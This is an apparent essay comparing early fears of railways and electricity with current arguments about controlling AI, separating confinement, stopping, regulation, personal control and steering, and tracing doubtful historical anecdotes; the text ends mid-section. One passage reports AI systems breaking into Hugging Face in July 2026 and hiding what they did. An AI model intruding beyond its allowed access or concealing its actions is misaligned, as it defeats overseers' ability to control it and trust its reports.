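# Railways, electricity and the fear that a technology cannot be controlled

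## What the comparison with railways and electricity claims

Railways and electricity alarmed some people when they were new, but most people in industrial countries now use them without worry. Writers on technology often mention them when a newer invention causes alarm, and at present that invention is usually artificial intelligence (AI). Some argue that fears about AI will pass, as fears of trains and electric wires did. Others argue that the comparison is not reassuring, because trains had brakes and electric circuits had switches, and AI has no equivalent.

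The first use is easy to find. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, calls history a helpful guide to times that feel unprecedented. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* describes nine earlier scares, from writing to the internet, though not railways or electric power, and predicts that AI will go the same way. *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, from the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie, predicts that somebody will be writing about the "Great AI Panic of the 2020s" in thirty years' time, but concedes that the loudest alarms now come from the people who build AI. Helmuth Trischler, head of research at the Deutsches Museum in Munich, is more careful. He says in Onusseit (2023), *Demonized inventions*, that such fears have "often" not materialized, which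 leaves open that some did.

Writers who make the second use tend to mention the switch more than the brake. The Moderate Voice's *The A.I. Peril* says that people in the early decades of computing reassured themselves that they could always "pull the plug", and doubts that anyone could now do it in time. An article in the Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi, *ஏஐ மனித கட்டுப்பாட்டை மீறி போனால் என்ன செய்வது?* ("What should be done if AI escapes human control?"), contrasts a household appliance that has one off button with AI, which runs on thousands of servers in many countries.

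Some writers use the comparison for both purposes. Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI* cites early fears of the steam engine to warn against panic, but argues that governments made industrial technology tolerable by regulating it and that they may have less time to regulate AI.

### When the two technologies arrived

Railways came first, by about half a century. The Stockton and Darlington line in the north of England opened in 1825 and relied partly on horses and on stationary engines that hauled wagons by cable. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened on 15 September 1830. According to Fyfe, in *On the Opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, 1830*, earlier railways had carried passengers and used steam locomotives, but this was the first in the modern form because locomotives did all the hauling and the line joined two important industrial towns. At trials the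 year before, the locomotive Rocket had pulled loads at up to 25 miles an hour, which amazed the spectators. On the opening day, Rocket fatally injured William Huskisson, a member of parliament. The company still began its public service the next morning and carried 6,104 ticketed passengers in the first week.

The line's promoters had planned mainly for freight, but within five years it was carrying half a million people a year, and passengers brought in most of the profit. In the 1840s investors poured money into new lines in a speculative boom known as the "railway mania". Fyfe reports that British companies had more than 6,000 miles of railway by the middle of the century.

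Electric power reached the public around 1880 as arc lighting, in which a current jumps across a gap between two carbon rods. Arc lamps suited streets and fairgrounds but not sitting rooms. They were too bright to look at, as the historian David Nye explains in BackStory's *Electric Feel*. New York companies strung their power lines overhead, among the telegraph and telephone wires, until in places people could hardly see the sky, according to Wiener Zeitung's *Der Teufel in den Drähten*. In September 1882 Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street station in lower Manhattan, which sent direct current to incandescent lamps in the surrounding blocks. Direct current at a voltage safe for lamps could not travel far without heavy losses. American companies began to supply alternating current in 1886. Transformers could raise its voltage for transmission and lower it at the far end, so one station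 could serve a wide area.

Supply to ordinary homes took much longer. About a third of American households had electricity in 1920 and about two thirds in 1930, and most farms waited longer still. So for most of the years when electricity frightened city people, it ran through other people's wires above the street. But rules came early in Britain. *The ‘Old AI’*, an essay on early electricity regulation, recounts that in 1882, the year Pearl Street opened, Parliament asked the electrical engineers' own society to draw up rules for the new installations.

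### Five senses of control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street's account of the speech, Burnham wants other nations to agree that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and "step in", and that independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. He also wants elected governments to shape the technology's future. These are different powers, and a country could have one of them without the others. Arguments about railways and electricity treat at least five such powers as if they were one.

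*Confinement* means controlling a technology by limiting where it can go or what it can reach. Rails, for example, limit where a train can go.

*Stopping* is control by being able to halt a technology in time. For example, a bicycle's brake gives the rider this kind of control only if it can stop the bicycle before the crossroads.

*Public regulation* is control by law and inspection over those who own and run a technology. Brookings means this kind of control when it argues that Americans never regulated the tracks and switches of the railways, only the effects of their use, such as rates and worker safety. This is too simple, since British law from 1889 and American law from 1893 required particular kinds of brake. But in either case the law regulated a company, which a court could fine.

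*Personal control* is how far a person exposed to a risk can avoid harm through their own skill or care. Someone who looks both ways before crossing a road exercises personal control.

*Steering* is a society's ability to choose whether, and in what form, a technology spreads. Examples include a town closing its main street to cars and the German government's decision to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The historian Gloria Calhoun, in Georgia Tech's *Fears, Promises, and Emerging Tech*, argues more generally that new technology "increases the range of possible paths but does not dictate which we follow".

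Someone who calls an express train well controlled and a passenger who complains of having no control over it may both be right. The rails confine the train, the driver can stop it, and public inspectors oversee the company that runs it. But the passenger can do almost nothing, and no amount of skill or attention on their part will help if the driver misses a signal. Steering is a separate matter, because even perfect brakes on every train would not limit a railway company's power over towns. BackStory's guest Nye describes how railway companies in the American Middle West decided where towns would stand, and could ruin an existing one by not stopping there.

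Much of the disagreement over AI looks different once the senses of "control" are separated. Freewheeling's *We’ve Seen This Before*, a blog post on the lessons of transport history, uses the railways as the precedent for its claim that "You can't stop people using it". Despite the word "stop", this claim is about steering a technology, and it leaves open whether an operator can halt a particular machine. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), a column in The Irish Times, argues that governments should certainly try to regulate AI but will probably fail. Somebody could accept that forecast and still think the off switch works. City AM's *Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they’ve always been* dismisses as a "false belief" the idea that a technology can overturn everything before society brings it under control. It argues that change is slow and that societies and markets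 can adapt, which doesn't address the worry that a machine can't be stopped.

### What makes an analogy sound

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the standard form of an argument by analogy. One thing, the source, resembles another, the target, in certain known respects. The source has some further feature, so the target has it too, or something like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty. In the first use of the comparison, railways and electricity are the source, AI is the target, and the further feature is that things turned out all right.

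Such an argument cannot be judged by counting resemblances, because a resemblance can be real and still have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to live in groups, but it does not follow that congruent line segments do.

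Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science writing in 1966, therefore asked for more than resemblance. One of her conditions, the causal condition, requires the features that source and target share to be causally connected, within the source, to the feature being inferred. Another, the no-essential-difference condition, rules out the argument if the target turns out to lack the properties and causes essential to the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal condition as on the right track but too strict, and gives Benjamin Franklin's argument about lightning as a counterexample. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and power to melt metals, and suggested that lightning would also be drawn to pointed metal. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal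 link between those twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal.

But Franklin could add "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can easily test whether a whole society will keep control of a technology, which seems a good reason to hold the railway comparison to something near Hesse's standard. Paul Bartha's 2010 account loosens that standard but keeps its purpose. Bartha requires a clear connection in the source, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the inferred one, and some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. For a historical argument about safety or control, this means the shared feature must be the one that produced the outcome.

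Calhoun's account of Montreal shows how easily one can pick the wrong feature to compare. The city's overhead wires blocked firefighters from burning buildings, and the poles were rotting. People knew the wires were dangerous, and city leaders tried for thirty years to bury them. As Calhoun tells it in the Georgia Tech article, the city finally began to do so because fire insurers threatened to stop offering casualty insurance in the city centre. If that is correct, anyone who wants to draw a lesson from Montreal for a new technology has to ask who could make a similar threat, because public awareness of a danger is weak evidence that it will be fixed.

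The same test applies to both uses of the railway comparison. In the first, the most obvious features that trains and AI share are novelty and the alarm it caused. It is hard to see how either could have made trains safe, unless the alarm pushed people to fit better brakes, in which case AI would need to share the brakes or the push. The second use at least relies on something that could have produced the outcome, but it has a different weakness. If AI really has nothing like a brake or a switch, the inference from trains to AI fails, but that failure is not evidence that AI is uncontrollable. AI might be controllable by some means that trains never needed. Showing that it is uncontrollable takes a separate argument about AI itself.

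*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes a more practical method for the same purpose, which Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard devised in the 1980s for officials who draw historical parallels too quickly. The official writes down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, then lists how it resembles the past case and how it differs. May's rule of thumb was that anyone who could not find at least three similarities and three differences needed to talk some more.

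The railway comparison meets that minimum. Railways, electricity and AI all drew extravagant hopes as well as fears. Rules lagged behind construction, at least at first, and critics worried about the power of the companies as well as about the machines. One difference, which TechCentral.ie concedes, is that AI's own builders are sounding the alarm. Another is that AI systems, unlike locomotives, can work against the people trying to control them. The Moderate Voice recounts that in July 2026 AI systems broke into the company Hugging Face and tried to conceal what they were doing. Pace may be a third difference. Brookings contrasts AI with the spindle, which took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe, but railways are a poor example of slowness, given how much Britain built in the twenty years after 1830.

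It is unclear whether the fears themselves were alike. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that trains and electric light, though much discussed, did not lead the public to expect that technology would destroy civilization. If so, the fears that passed were different from those that now trouble people most about AI. However, Palladium says trains began to intrude on daily life in about the 1860s, which is late for a country where one line was already carrying half a million people a year in the 1830s.

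A summary of the method published by NASA's history office includes the advice to ask "What is the story?" instead of "What is the problem?" The first use of the comparison leaves out most of the story. It covers only the beginning, when people are afraid, and the end, when they are not, and it rests on the assumption that the fear faded because the danger had always been small. The fear could also have faded because engineers and inspectors reduced the danger, or because people got used to a number of deaths that they would once have found shocking.

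## What people feared about railways, and what was invented later

The reasons people stopped fearing railways depend partly on what they had feared. In the 1820s and 1830s, critics objected to railways on many grounds, and only some concerned control of the machine. Some of the best-known warnings are doubtful, because later writers copied them from one another and nobody has found the originals.

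### Runaway engines

Stories of steam engines getting out of their makers' control are older than passenger railways. Two early examples involve machines that had no rails to confine them. Pike's 1888 collection, *Railway Adventures and Anecdotes*, tells of a French inventor named Cugnot whose steam carriage knocked down a wall and was then put in storage because it was considered dangerous. In 1784 the engineer William Murdoch tested a model little more than a foot high, at night, on a path near Redruth in Cornwall. It outran him, and the parish clergyman saw it and took it for the Devil.

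The most quoted early fear of the railway itself dates from March 1825, when a writer in the Quarterly Review, a London journal, mocked the idea of carrying passengers at eighteen or twenty miles an hour. He said the people of Woolwich would as soon let themselves be fired off on a military rocket as "trust themselves to the mercy of such a machine, going at such a rate". The writer favoured railways, although the quotation suggests otherwise out of context, and he made the comparison to separate his own sober hopes from the promises of enthusiasts. His worry about losing control of the machine was sensible at a time when nobody could stop a fast train quickly. But he was wrong about what people would put up with, as they were travelling at that speed five years later.

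Exploding boilers were another reasonable worry. In 1828 the boiler of Locomotion, the first engine on the Stockton and Darlington line, burst and killed its driver.

The evidence that people feared engines roaming the streets is weaker. One of the Acts of Parliament for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway forbade locomotives in Manchester and Salford except on authorised lines. *When Railways Were New*, a popular account in Railway Wonders of the World, suggests that people imagined the engines running loose "like wild beasts", but it gives no sources for its anecdotes. The remark is probably a joke, and the rule could just as well have been about smoke, noise and property.

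### Tunnels, speed and land

People worried about the effects of speed on the body before there were trains. In England in 1798, the historian Niebuhr found the motion of a coach at seven miles an hour "quite too unnatural" to bear for long. Pike also reports that around the same time somebody seriously advised Lord Campbell to break his coach journey from Scotland to London with a day's rest at York, because passengers who went straight through at eight miles an hour had supposedly died of apoplexy.

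When railways came, English doctors worried mainly about tunnels. According to Railway Wonders of the World, one expected tunnels to cause colds and consumption, and another thought the noise and sudden darkness would give passengers "a thrill of annihilation". A "distinguished man of science", probably the French astronomer François Arago, warned of pleurisy. When Parliament debated the Great Western Railway's second Bill in 1835, opponents called the proposed Box Tunnel "monstrous" and said its length made it dangerous. George Stephenson and the line's engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, had to convince the House of Commons that engine fumes would not smother passengers.

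Some doctors feared that the air in railway tunnels would make passengers ill, which an inspection could at least partly test. In 1837 two medical men, two surveyors and a lecturer in chemistry examined the Primrose Hill Tunnel in London. They saw steam near the roof but found the air clear for many feet above their heads, and judged a well-built tunnel no more dangerous than an open railway or a turnpike road. They could not learn from one visit how years of heavy traffic would affect the air, and smoke did become a nuisance on London's underground steam lines later in the century. But this was not a fear of losing control, because if the doctors had been right, passengers would have become ill even on a train in perfect order with a careful driver.

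Landowners did fear losing control, but of their land and position rather than of the engine. Sir Astley Cooper, who had been surgeon to George IV, told the engineer Robert Stephenson that if Parliament allowed this sort of thing it would soon "destroy the nobility". In 1832 the House of Lords rejected the Bill for the London and Birmingham Railway. The company then tripled its £250,000 budget for land and compensation, and the Bill passed the next year, which suggests that price had been a large part of the objection. Fyfe describes a rural crowd that stoned surveyors for the Liverpool and Manchester line and smashed one of their instruments. The surveyors came back by moonlight and had guns fired in the distance as a decoy. The crowds included farm tenants and labourers who distrusted machinery, as well as men on the landowners' side. All of these opponents wanted to steer the railway's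 development by having a say in whether it came at all.

Some stories of local opposition to railways are legends too. Railway Wonders of the World repeats the story that the people of Northampton kept the London and Birmingham line away from their town and had to beg for a branch a few years later. The local historian Joan Wake disputed this in 1935, arguing that the engineers avoided Northampton because it lies low in a valley and the gradients would have been too steep.

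### The death of William Huskisson

Huskisson's death at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway gave critics a real accident to cite. The trains had stopped for water at Parkside, seventeen miles from Liverpool, and passengers climbed down although the company had warned them not to. Huskisson walked over to the carriage of the Duke of Wellington, the prime minister, who had dismissed him from the cabinet, and the two men shook hands. Then Rocket approached on the other track. *Notes on Railroad Accidents*, written in 1879 by Adams, a former railroad commissioner of Massachusetts, describes the engine as coming up slowly and so quietly that hardly anyone noticed. Huskisson, who was lame, tried to get round the open carriage door. Rocket struck the door, which threw him down, and a wheel crushed his leg.

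A coroner's jury called Huskisson's death accidental and cleared the company and its machinery of blame. The verdict made it a matter of personal control, since a more careful man would have lived. But the company had also chosen how to run the event. *The Death of Huskisson, Part 1* (vrsimility, 2024) reconstructs it as a kind of review, with trains passing slowly before the crowds and sometimes reversing to pass again. Rocket was due to run through the station without stopping, because its watering place was on the far side.

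Contemporaries reacted in different ways. The Times's correspondent put off describing the railway because it seemed "comparatively uninteresting" beside the accident. The politician Henry Brougham wrote privately the next day about the "folly" of seven hundred people travelling at fifteen miles an hour, but at a later public dinner he mourned his friend and praised the railway as a conquest over nature. A letter reproduced in Number One London's *William Huskisson* (2019) is about politics, not speed or machines. Its writer calculates that the government has lost one of its most formidable opponents. The directors urged Wellington to let the procession go on to Manchester, both to prevent a riot among the waiting crowd and to show that this had been a "mere accident". Weavers in Manchester reportedly threw stones at the trains, but they were angry about machines that took their work and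 a prime minister who opposed reform.

Adams believed that a "vague apprehension" hung over railway travel for a time afterwards, and that the speed at which an engine had carried the dying man to get help made it worse. An early biographer of George Stephenson, quoted by Fyfe, celebrated the same ride as a world record of thirty-six miles an hour. Adams was writing almost fifty years later and names nobody who stayed at home out of fear. He quotes an early description of the line whose author evidently thought the public needed reassurance, and explained that the carriages were so heavy that passengers did not notice when a carriage ran over somebody.

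### The Bavarian report and the Lardner quotation

The most famous warning about railways comes from Bavaria, where Germany's first steam line opened between Nuremberg and Fürth in December 1835. In the usual version, a royal medical board advised the state to ban steam travel because the rapid movement would give passengers a mental illness, "delirium furiosum". The board also warned that even seeing a locomotive at full speed could give bystanders the illness. If travellers insisted on taking the risk, it advised, the state should at least protect everyone else with a six-foot fence on both sides of the track.

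Joerges (1994), in *Expertise Lost*, traced the quotation. He took it from a history by Rolf Peter Sieferle, who took it from a collection of documents. The editor of that collection cites a book first published in 1912, which gives no source. The first historian to mention the report was Heinrich von Treitschke, a Prussian who wanted to ridicule the narrow local loyalties of southern Germany. Many others repeated the story, mostly to show that early fears of a technology prove groundless once people have mastered it. Hitler used it in *Mein Kampf* to sneer at experts.

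In 1920 the historian Franz Feldhaus doubted that the report was authentic. Several researchers then searched the Bavarian archives for it without success, and the transport archive in Nuremberg eventually decided that it had never existed. The text survives in two slightly different wordings, which led to a theory that both were translations from Latin, but Sieferle found that doctors no longer wrote such opinions in Latin at the time. He wondered whether somebody in France had made it up, but admitted that he had no evidence. An anniversary volume from the 1980s gives a humbler possible origin, a barber ranked as a "second class healer" who raged that steam and speed would make people ill and that even watching a train go by could cause vertigo.

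Much of Joerges's article is satire, including a sociologist who argues that the failure to find the report proves it was real. Archives do lose papers, and a missing document may once have existed, but the evidence against this one goes beyond its absence. Deutinger (2012), in *Über „fortschaffende Mechanik“ und „eiserne Kunststraßen“*, an article for the Bavarian Academy of Sciences, calls the medical report a legend and describes expert opinions that do survive. They date from 1815 and 1826 and concern the mostly horse-drawn railways of the engineer Joseph von Baader. The experts wrote about mechanics, novelty and cost. Government officials added that railways would be profitable only in special cases.

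Local objections were just as practical. Endres (1985), in *Warum wurde die erste Eisenbahn zwischen Nürnberg und Fürth gebaut?* ("Why was the first railway built between Nuremberg and Fürth?"), reports that Fürth's merchants rejected the idea in 1825 because the road was too narrow, the land would cost too much and local carriers would lose work. By November 1833 the company had 207 shareholders, including a few doctors. A hostile medical board could still have existed, but its report would have helped the line's opponents, and the arguments Endres found them using were about money and jobs. Gizmodo has still retold the story as a real study, including the Latin name.

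Another popular story is that Dionysius Lardner, a London professor and popular writer on science, claimed that passengers on fast trains would die of asphyxia. Hooniverse's *Thursday Trivia* quotes the claim from a Californian newspaper and comments that there is no record of Lardner holding this opinion, but Hooniverse is a car blog, so this does not settle the matter. Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner* has the passengers suffocating in tunnels instead. Lardner's own writing is better evidence. In an 1840 book, quoted in Tring Local History Museum's *Development of the Steam Locomotive (I.)*, he marvelled that a train could cover more than thirty miles in little over an hour and called this "a matter of daily and almost hourly occurrence". He could hardly have thought then that thirty miles an hour was fatal, though he might have made such a claim earlier, or about much higher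 speeds.

Biographers of Brunel tell a story that may explain the quotation. During the dispute over the Box Tunnel, Lardner is supposed to have calculated that a train whose brakes failed on the slope inside would come out at 120 miles an hour, a figure that ignored friction and air resistance. If so, he was worried about a runaway train, and later writers may have combined that with the separate fear of bad air. Similar stories were told about him. In the nineteenth century, Scientific American's *Scientific Men Misrepresented* discussed the claim that he had proved it impossible to cross the Atlantic by steam.

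### Railway spine and railway madmen

Doctors argued about the health effects of railways mainly in the 1860s, when trains were already part of ordinary life. In 1862 *The Lancet*, the British medical journal, published the findings of a commission on railway travel and public health. The commission examined vibration, noise, eye strain and the nervous strain of hurrying for trains, and was most concerned about people who travelled every day. It broadly concluded that healthy people could travel without harm but that constant travel might wear down those who were already weak. It did not propose any bans. At about the same time, German doctors disagreed about the health of engine drivers. Hörnemann, of the railway museum in Lette, describes one doctor who reported that the drivers were mostly in excellent health and gaining weight. Because this doctor worked for a railway, Hörnemann finds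 the report less credible than one from an independent doctor would have been.

A harder dispute concerned the victims of collisions. In 1866 John Eric Erichsen, a professor of surgery in London, published lectures on passengers who seemed unhurt after a crash but later developed pain, weakness, loss of memory or paralysis. He thought the jolt had damaged the spinal cord in ways a surgeon could not see. The condition became known as "railway spine", and Leyden used the English term in the title of a German case report in 1878, *Ein Fall von Rückenmarkserschütterung durch Eisenbahn-Unfall (Railway-Spine)*. A great deal of money depended on the diagnosis, because injured passengers could claim compensation. In 1883 Herbert Page, surgeon to the London and North Western Railway, argued that fright alone could produce the same symptoms. His employer had an interest in that explanation, but it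 is closer to the modern view than Erichsen's. IanVisits, a London website, describes railway spine as a forerunner of post-traumatic stress disorder.

These patients had been in railway accidents and were not simply frightened by a new machine. The later disappearance of the diagnosis can be explained without assuming that they were foolish or that the railway was harmless.

Passengers also feared the "railway madman". British carriages were divided into closed compartments with no corridor, so a passenger could not leave until the next station. In July 1864 a robber murdered Thomas Briggs, a banker, in a first-class compartment in London. A month later newspapers reported that a sailor on a non-stop train to Peterborough had accused the other passengers of robbing him and tried to climb out of the window. They held him down and passed messages from carriage to carriage towards the guard,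 but the train did not stop before Peterborough. Similar reports appeared through the 1860s and 1870s. The Saturday Review called the compartment a prison in which a traveller might find himself with "assassins or lunatics".

This was a fear of losing personal control because another passenger was out of control. The alarm cord was a practical remedy that let passengers call for help. Some modern accounts go further and say that Victorians thought the motion of trains drove men mad, as in the title of History Facts' *People thought trains would cause “railway madmen”*. Their evidence is thin. The 1864 reports attributed the sailor's behaviour to delirium tremens, which comes from alcohol withdrawal. IanVisits cites the psychiatrist Henry Maudsley, but the sentence it quotes is about the complexity of the mind in general and does not mention trains.

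### What passengers and investors did

In 1875 opponents of a railway in China claimed that in countries with railways nobody used them except on very urgent business. Passenger numbers can disprove such a claim. The Liverpool and Manchester line soon carried half a million people a year, up from an annual rate of about 317,000 in its first week, so any fear after Huskisson's death did not stop large numbers of people from travelling on it.

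The same numbers are weaker evidence of how passengers felt, because they count journeys rather than people. A merchant who travelled twice a week appears about a hundred times a year, while a neighbour who was too frightened to go does not appear at all. Passengers also had less choice as railways put stagecoaches out of business. Adams found no disaster with a large loss of life in the eleven years after Huskisson's death, and put much of this down to luck. In April 1836 an axle broke on the Liverpool and Manchester line and a train rolled down a twenty-foot embankment with its passengers locked inside, but nobody died. In 1842 an accident on the line between Versailles and Paris killed about fifty people, many of them trapped behind locked doors. The French writer Eugène Huzar later took such disasters as warnings about technology in general.

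Building continued after that. *Auf falschem Gleis*, a history of railway accidents from Verlag Regionalkultur, gives the length of the German network as 240 kilometres in 1839, 1,742 in 1844 and 5,443 in 1849. Thirteen German companies had sold their shares easily between 1835 and 1837, and officials' doubts were about finance, politics and society, and hardly ever about medicine. The investment strongly suggests that shareholders expected other people to travel by train, but it reveals little about whether they were afraid to do so themselves. There was public enthusiasm too. *Rail Roads and Steam Carriages*, a leaflet of 1832, reprinted a long account of the expected benefits while Parliament was considering the London and Birmingham line, and a religious pamphlet of about 1840 presented the steam engine as a gift of providence.

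Accident insurance seems to be a more direct measure of fear. From 1849 the Railway Passengers Assurance Company sold cover at British stations. A third-class passenger could pay a penny to insure a single journey, and the company would pay £200 if an accident on that journey killed the passenger. Since £200 was 48,000 pence, the company would break even on deaths alone if one journey in 48,000 was fatal. The Liverpool and Manchester line carried half a million passengers a year, so that rate would have meant about ten deaths annually, and nothing in Adams's account of the line's early years suggests so many. The company also had to pay for injuries and staff, but its customers were probably paying more than the risk was worth. They may have been afraid, or they may have thought a penny was a small price for leaving their families £200 if they died.

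A person could fear trains and still travel on them, so passenger numbers don't show how many travellers were afraid. Charles Dickens survived a serious railway accident at Staplehurst in Kent in 1865 and continued to tour the country by train to give readings. *The Modern Accident* recounts that a companion saw him writhe with nervousness whenever an express gathered speed.

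## What people feared about electricity: real deaths and interested warnings

New Yorkers in the 1880s walked under electric wires every day and could not tell which ones could kill, whereas people who feared trains in the 1830s could keep away from the track. The alarm about the wires had a firmer basis than most early fears of the railway because it followed real deaths in the street. But some of the loudest warnings came from people selling a rival system.

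### How a harmless wire became deadly

Telegraph and telephone wires carried currents too weak to hurt anyone, while the wires for arc lamps often ran at two thousand volts or more. Both hung above the same streets. When a telephone wire broke, it could fall across a lighting wire and trail on the pavement. In April 1888 a fifteen-year-old pedlar named Moses Streiffer touched a dangling wire on East Broadway and died. *Invisible but Essential*, Mandelstam's history of electrification for New York schools, quotes the Tribune's comment that it was "almost a pity that it wasn't a millionaire", since a richer victim might have got the wires put underground.

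That June, the electrical engineer Harold Brown explained how arc-light circuits could shock people in *Letter from Harold P Brown to New York Post*. He wrote that a circuit was safe to touch as long as its insulation was perfect, because the current had nowhere else to go. But rain or a worn covering could connect the circuit to the ground at one point. If someone standing on damp ground then touched the circuit at another point, part of the current would bypass the lamps in between and flow through the person's body. The shock grew with the number of lamps bypassed. Each lamp needed about fifty volts, so twenty lamps would mean roughly a thousand.

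Only insulation therefore confined the current, and Brown thought the insulation in use was disgraceful. The paint on the usual covering, "underwriters' wire", dried out within months, and other wires then rubbed through the cotton. Electricians called it "undertaker's wire". Unlike a derailment, current escaping from a wire was invisible.

This also made it hard to stop the current in time. On 4 November 1889, a horse on Fourth Avenue stepped on a fallen telephone wire that had touched a lighting wire. According to the Ann Arbor Register's *The Deadly Wires*, the horse slowly burned to death, and the driver and a police sergeant received shocks. In *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison*, Brown argued that staff at an alternating-current station could not detect such a leak, because their instruments did not distinguish current passing through lamps from current passing through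 a body.

Pedestrians also had little personal control. Brown blamed some of the dead electrical workers for handling wires they knew were live, but most of the other victims had only touched something that looked harmless.

### The New York wire panic

Overhead wires spread because raising poles cost far less than digging trenches. Competing companies rarely shared a pole. The Brush company began lighting Manhattan's avenues with arc lamps in 1880, and the city had more than fifteen hundred of them by 1886, according to the City University of New York's history of the blizzard of 1888. From 1884 the city repeatedly ordered companies to bury their wires, but businessmen such as Jay Gould, the head of the telegraph company Western Union, won court injunctions against each order.

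The blizzard of March 1888 brought down poles all over New York, and the electric companies shut off most of their current. Brush still threatened to leave if the city forced it to bury its wires. Hugh Grant, who became mayor in January 1889, promised to get rid of the overhead wires but spent most of the year in legal disputes.

On 8 October 1889 a live wire killed a lineman named Charles Erdmann. Two days later the New York Sun's *Mayor Grant Right* reported the mayor's view that no insulation could make such wires safe. A live wire killed John Feeks the next day.

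Feeks, who worked for Western Union, was untangling telegraph wires on a pole in a busy part of lower Manhattan. *Wired Fears*, an essay on the history of science site Shells and Pebbles, explains that he expected only low voltage. He wore spiked boots to grip the pole and left off his rubber boots and gloves. But one of the wires had touched a high-voltage lighting line some blocks away. Feeks slipped, grabbed a wire, and died in front of the lunchtime crowd. His body hung there for more than an hour, giving off sparks and flames, while thousands of people watched.

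On 14 October Grant ordered the high-voltage arc lights off. *New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes, 2004) describes more than a thousand lamps going out, leaving the streets in "endless tunnels of gloom". Officials could evidently stop the current, but only by giving up the light. The companies obtained another injunction, which delayed the removal of their wires. Then the courts stopped protecting the companies, and city crews began to chop down poles and miles of wire.

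Papers Past's *Electric Lighting*, a report reprinted in New Zealand, said that public electric lighting in New York had "utterly collapsed". Brush had dismissed about five hundred men, and the city was preparing to go back to gas. Gas from leaking mains had also seeped into the new conduits for electric wires and exploded, in one case throwing several tons of pavement into the air. The report added that the gas companies were "elated".

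Electric lighting survived the panic. Over the next few years the poles came down, and the companies buried thousands of wires. Sullivan (1995), in *Fearing electricity*, concludes that most New Yorkers could not give up electrical technology despite their fears. He also finds that Americans of the period worried that they had no control over the pace and direction of change, as well as about shocks. The panic is therefore poor evidence that people rejected electricity. They objected to how the companies had installed it, and in New York they got that changed.

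### How many people died

The counts of deaths disagree, and several probably go back to Brown. He collected reports of deaths from electric lighting across the country. In a letter to Edison of 22 October 1889, he gave ten for 1886, nineteen for 1887 and forty-two for 1888. He thought he had found little more than half of the true number. His list for July to October 1889 contains eighteen deaths, six of them in New York within five weeks. Most of the victims worked for electric, telephone or telegraph companies, but the list also includes two clerks, two fruit dealers and a child.

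The Auckland Star's *Deaths from Electricity* (1890) reports 116 deaths in the United States over nine years, including twenty-five in New York City in the last two. It attributes these figures to official records, but they divide the deaths by type of current in the same way Brown did, so they may not be independent of him. The article also cites the view of a trade journal, the Electrician, that interested parties had deliberately spread alarming reports. According to h2g2's *The Accidental Electrocution of John Feeks*, the New York Evening World had counted only two deaths and seventeen injuries in two years, but h2g2 is a volunteer-written encyclopedia and not a strong source.

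Even by the highest of these figures, 25 deaths in two years, the average risk in New York was small. The city had about one and a half million people, so about one person in 120,000 died each year. The risk to each lineman was much greater because there were so few of them. The trend was also a reason to worry, since deaths had roughly doubled each year by Brown's count and the companies were still putting up wires.

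### The campaign against alternating current

Edison's companies sold direct current at low voltage. Their main competitor was George Westinghouse, a Pittsburgh manufacturer whose system sent alternating current through the streets at a thousand volts and reduced the voltage to fifty or less for the house. By 1888 Westinghouse was winning. In a paid advertisement that December, *Letter from Westinghouse Electric Co, George Westinghouse, Jr. to New York Post*, he claimed orders for 48,000 lights in October alone, compared with 44,000 that Edison's company had sold for central stations in a whole year.

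The Edison company had attacked first. In February 1888, as *The Parrot and the Igloo* recounts, it published an eighty-two-page pamphlet called *A Warning*, with an appendix on people killed by alternating current. Brown's letter to the Evening Post followed in June. Most of it concerned badly run arc lights, but at the end he called alternating current "damnable" and proposed a limit of three hundred volts, which would have made Westinghouse's system useless over a wide area.

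*Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958) reports that Edison let Brown experiment on animals at his laboratory and lent him his assistant, Arthur Kennelly. On 30 July 1888 Brown killed a dog with alternating current before an invited audience at Columbia College. Further experiments, arranged by an officer of the Edison Electric Light Company, followed at Edison's laboratory that winter.

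Westinghouse's objection to these experiments was reasonable. Brown and his helpers had used large, wet contacts, placed so that the current went through the brain and spinal cord. In most accidents the current entered through a hand, where the skin resisted it more. Westinghouse wrote that an ounce of lead can hit a person in a hundred places without lasting harm, or kill at once when a rifle fires it into a vital part. His evidence was that many people had survived shocks of a thousand volts, including a wireman who held on for three minutes. But he had chosen his examples too, and because they were all survivors, they could not show how often such shocks killed.

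The electric chair gave Brown better publicity than any experiment. New York had decided in 1888 to execute criminals by electricity, and the law did not specify which kind of current. Brown arranged to supply the prisons with Westinghouse generators, and Thomson-Houston, another of Westinghouse's competitors, helped him obtain them. He also sent out a circular with "executioner's current" in bold type. In August 1889 the New York Sun printed forty-five letters that exposed his dealings with Westinghouse's competitors. Brown offered a $500 reward for the conviction of whoever had stolen papers from his desk, which Hughes takes as a sign that the letters were genuine.

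### Edison's article and Westinghouse's reply

Feeks's death gave Edison a larger audience. Clarke, a newspaper editor who had seen Feeks die, wrote to Edison the same day that the public wanted "a strong word from a strong man" (*Letter from Joseph Ignatius Constantine Clarke, New York Journal*). Three days later the North American Review asked Edison for an article and urged him to hurry, because readers would soon forget the circumstances.

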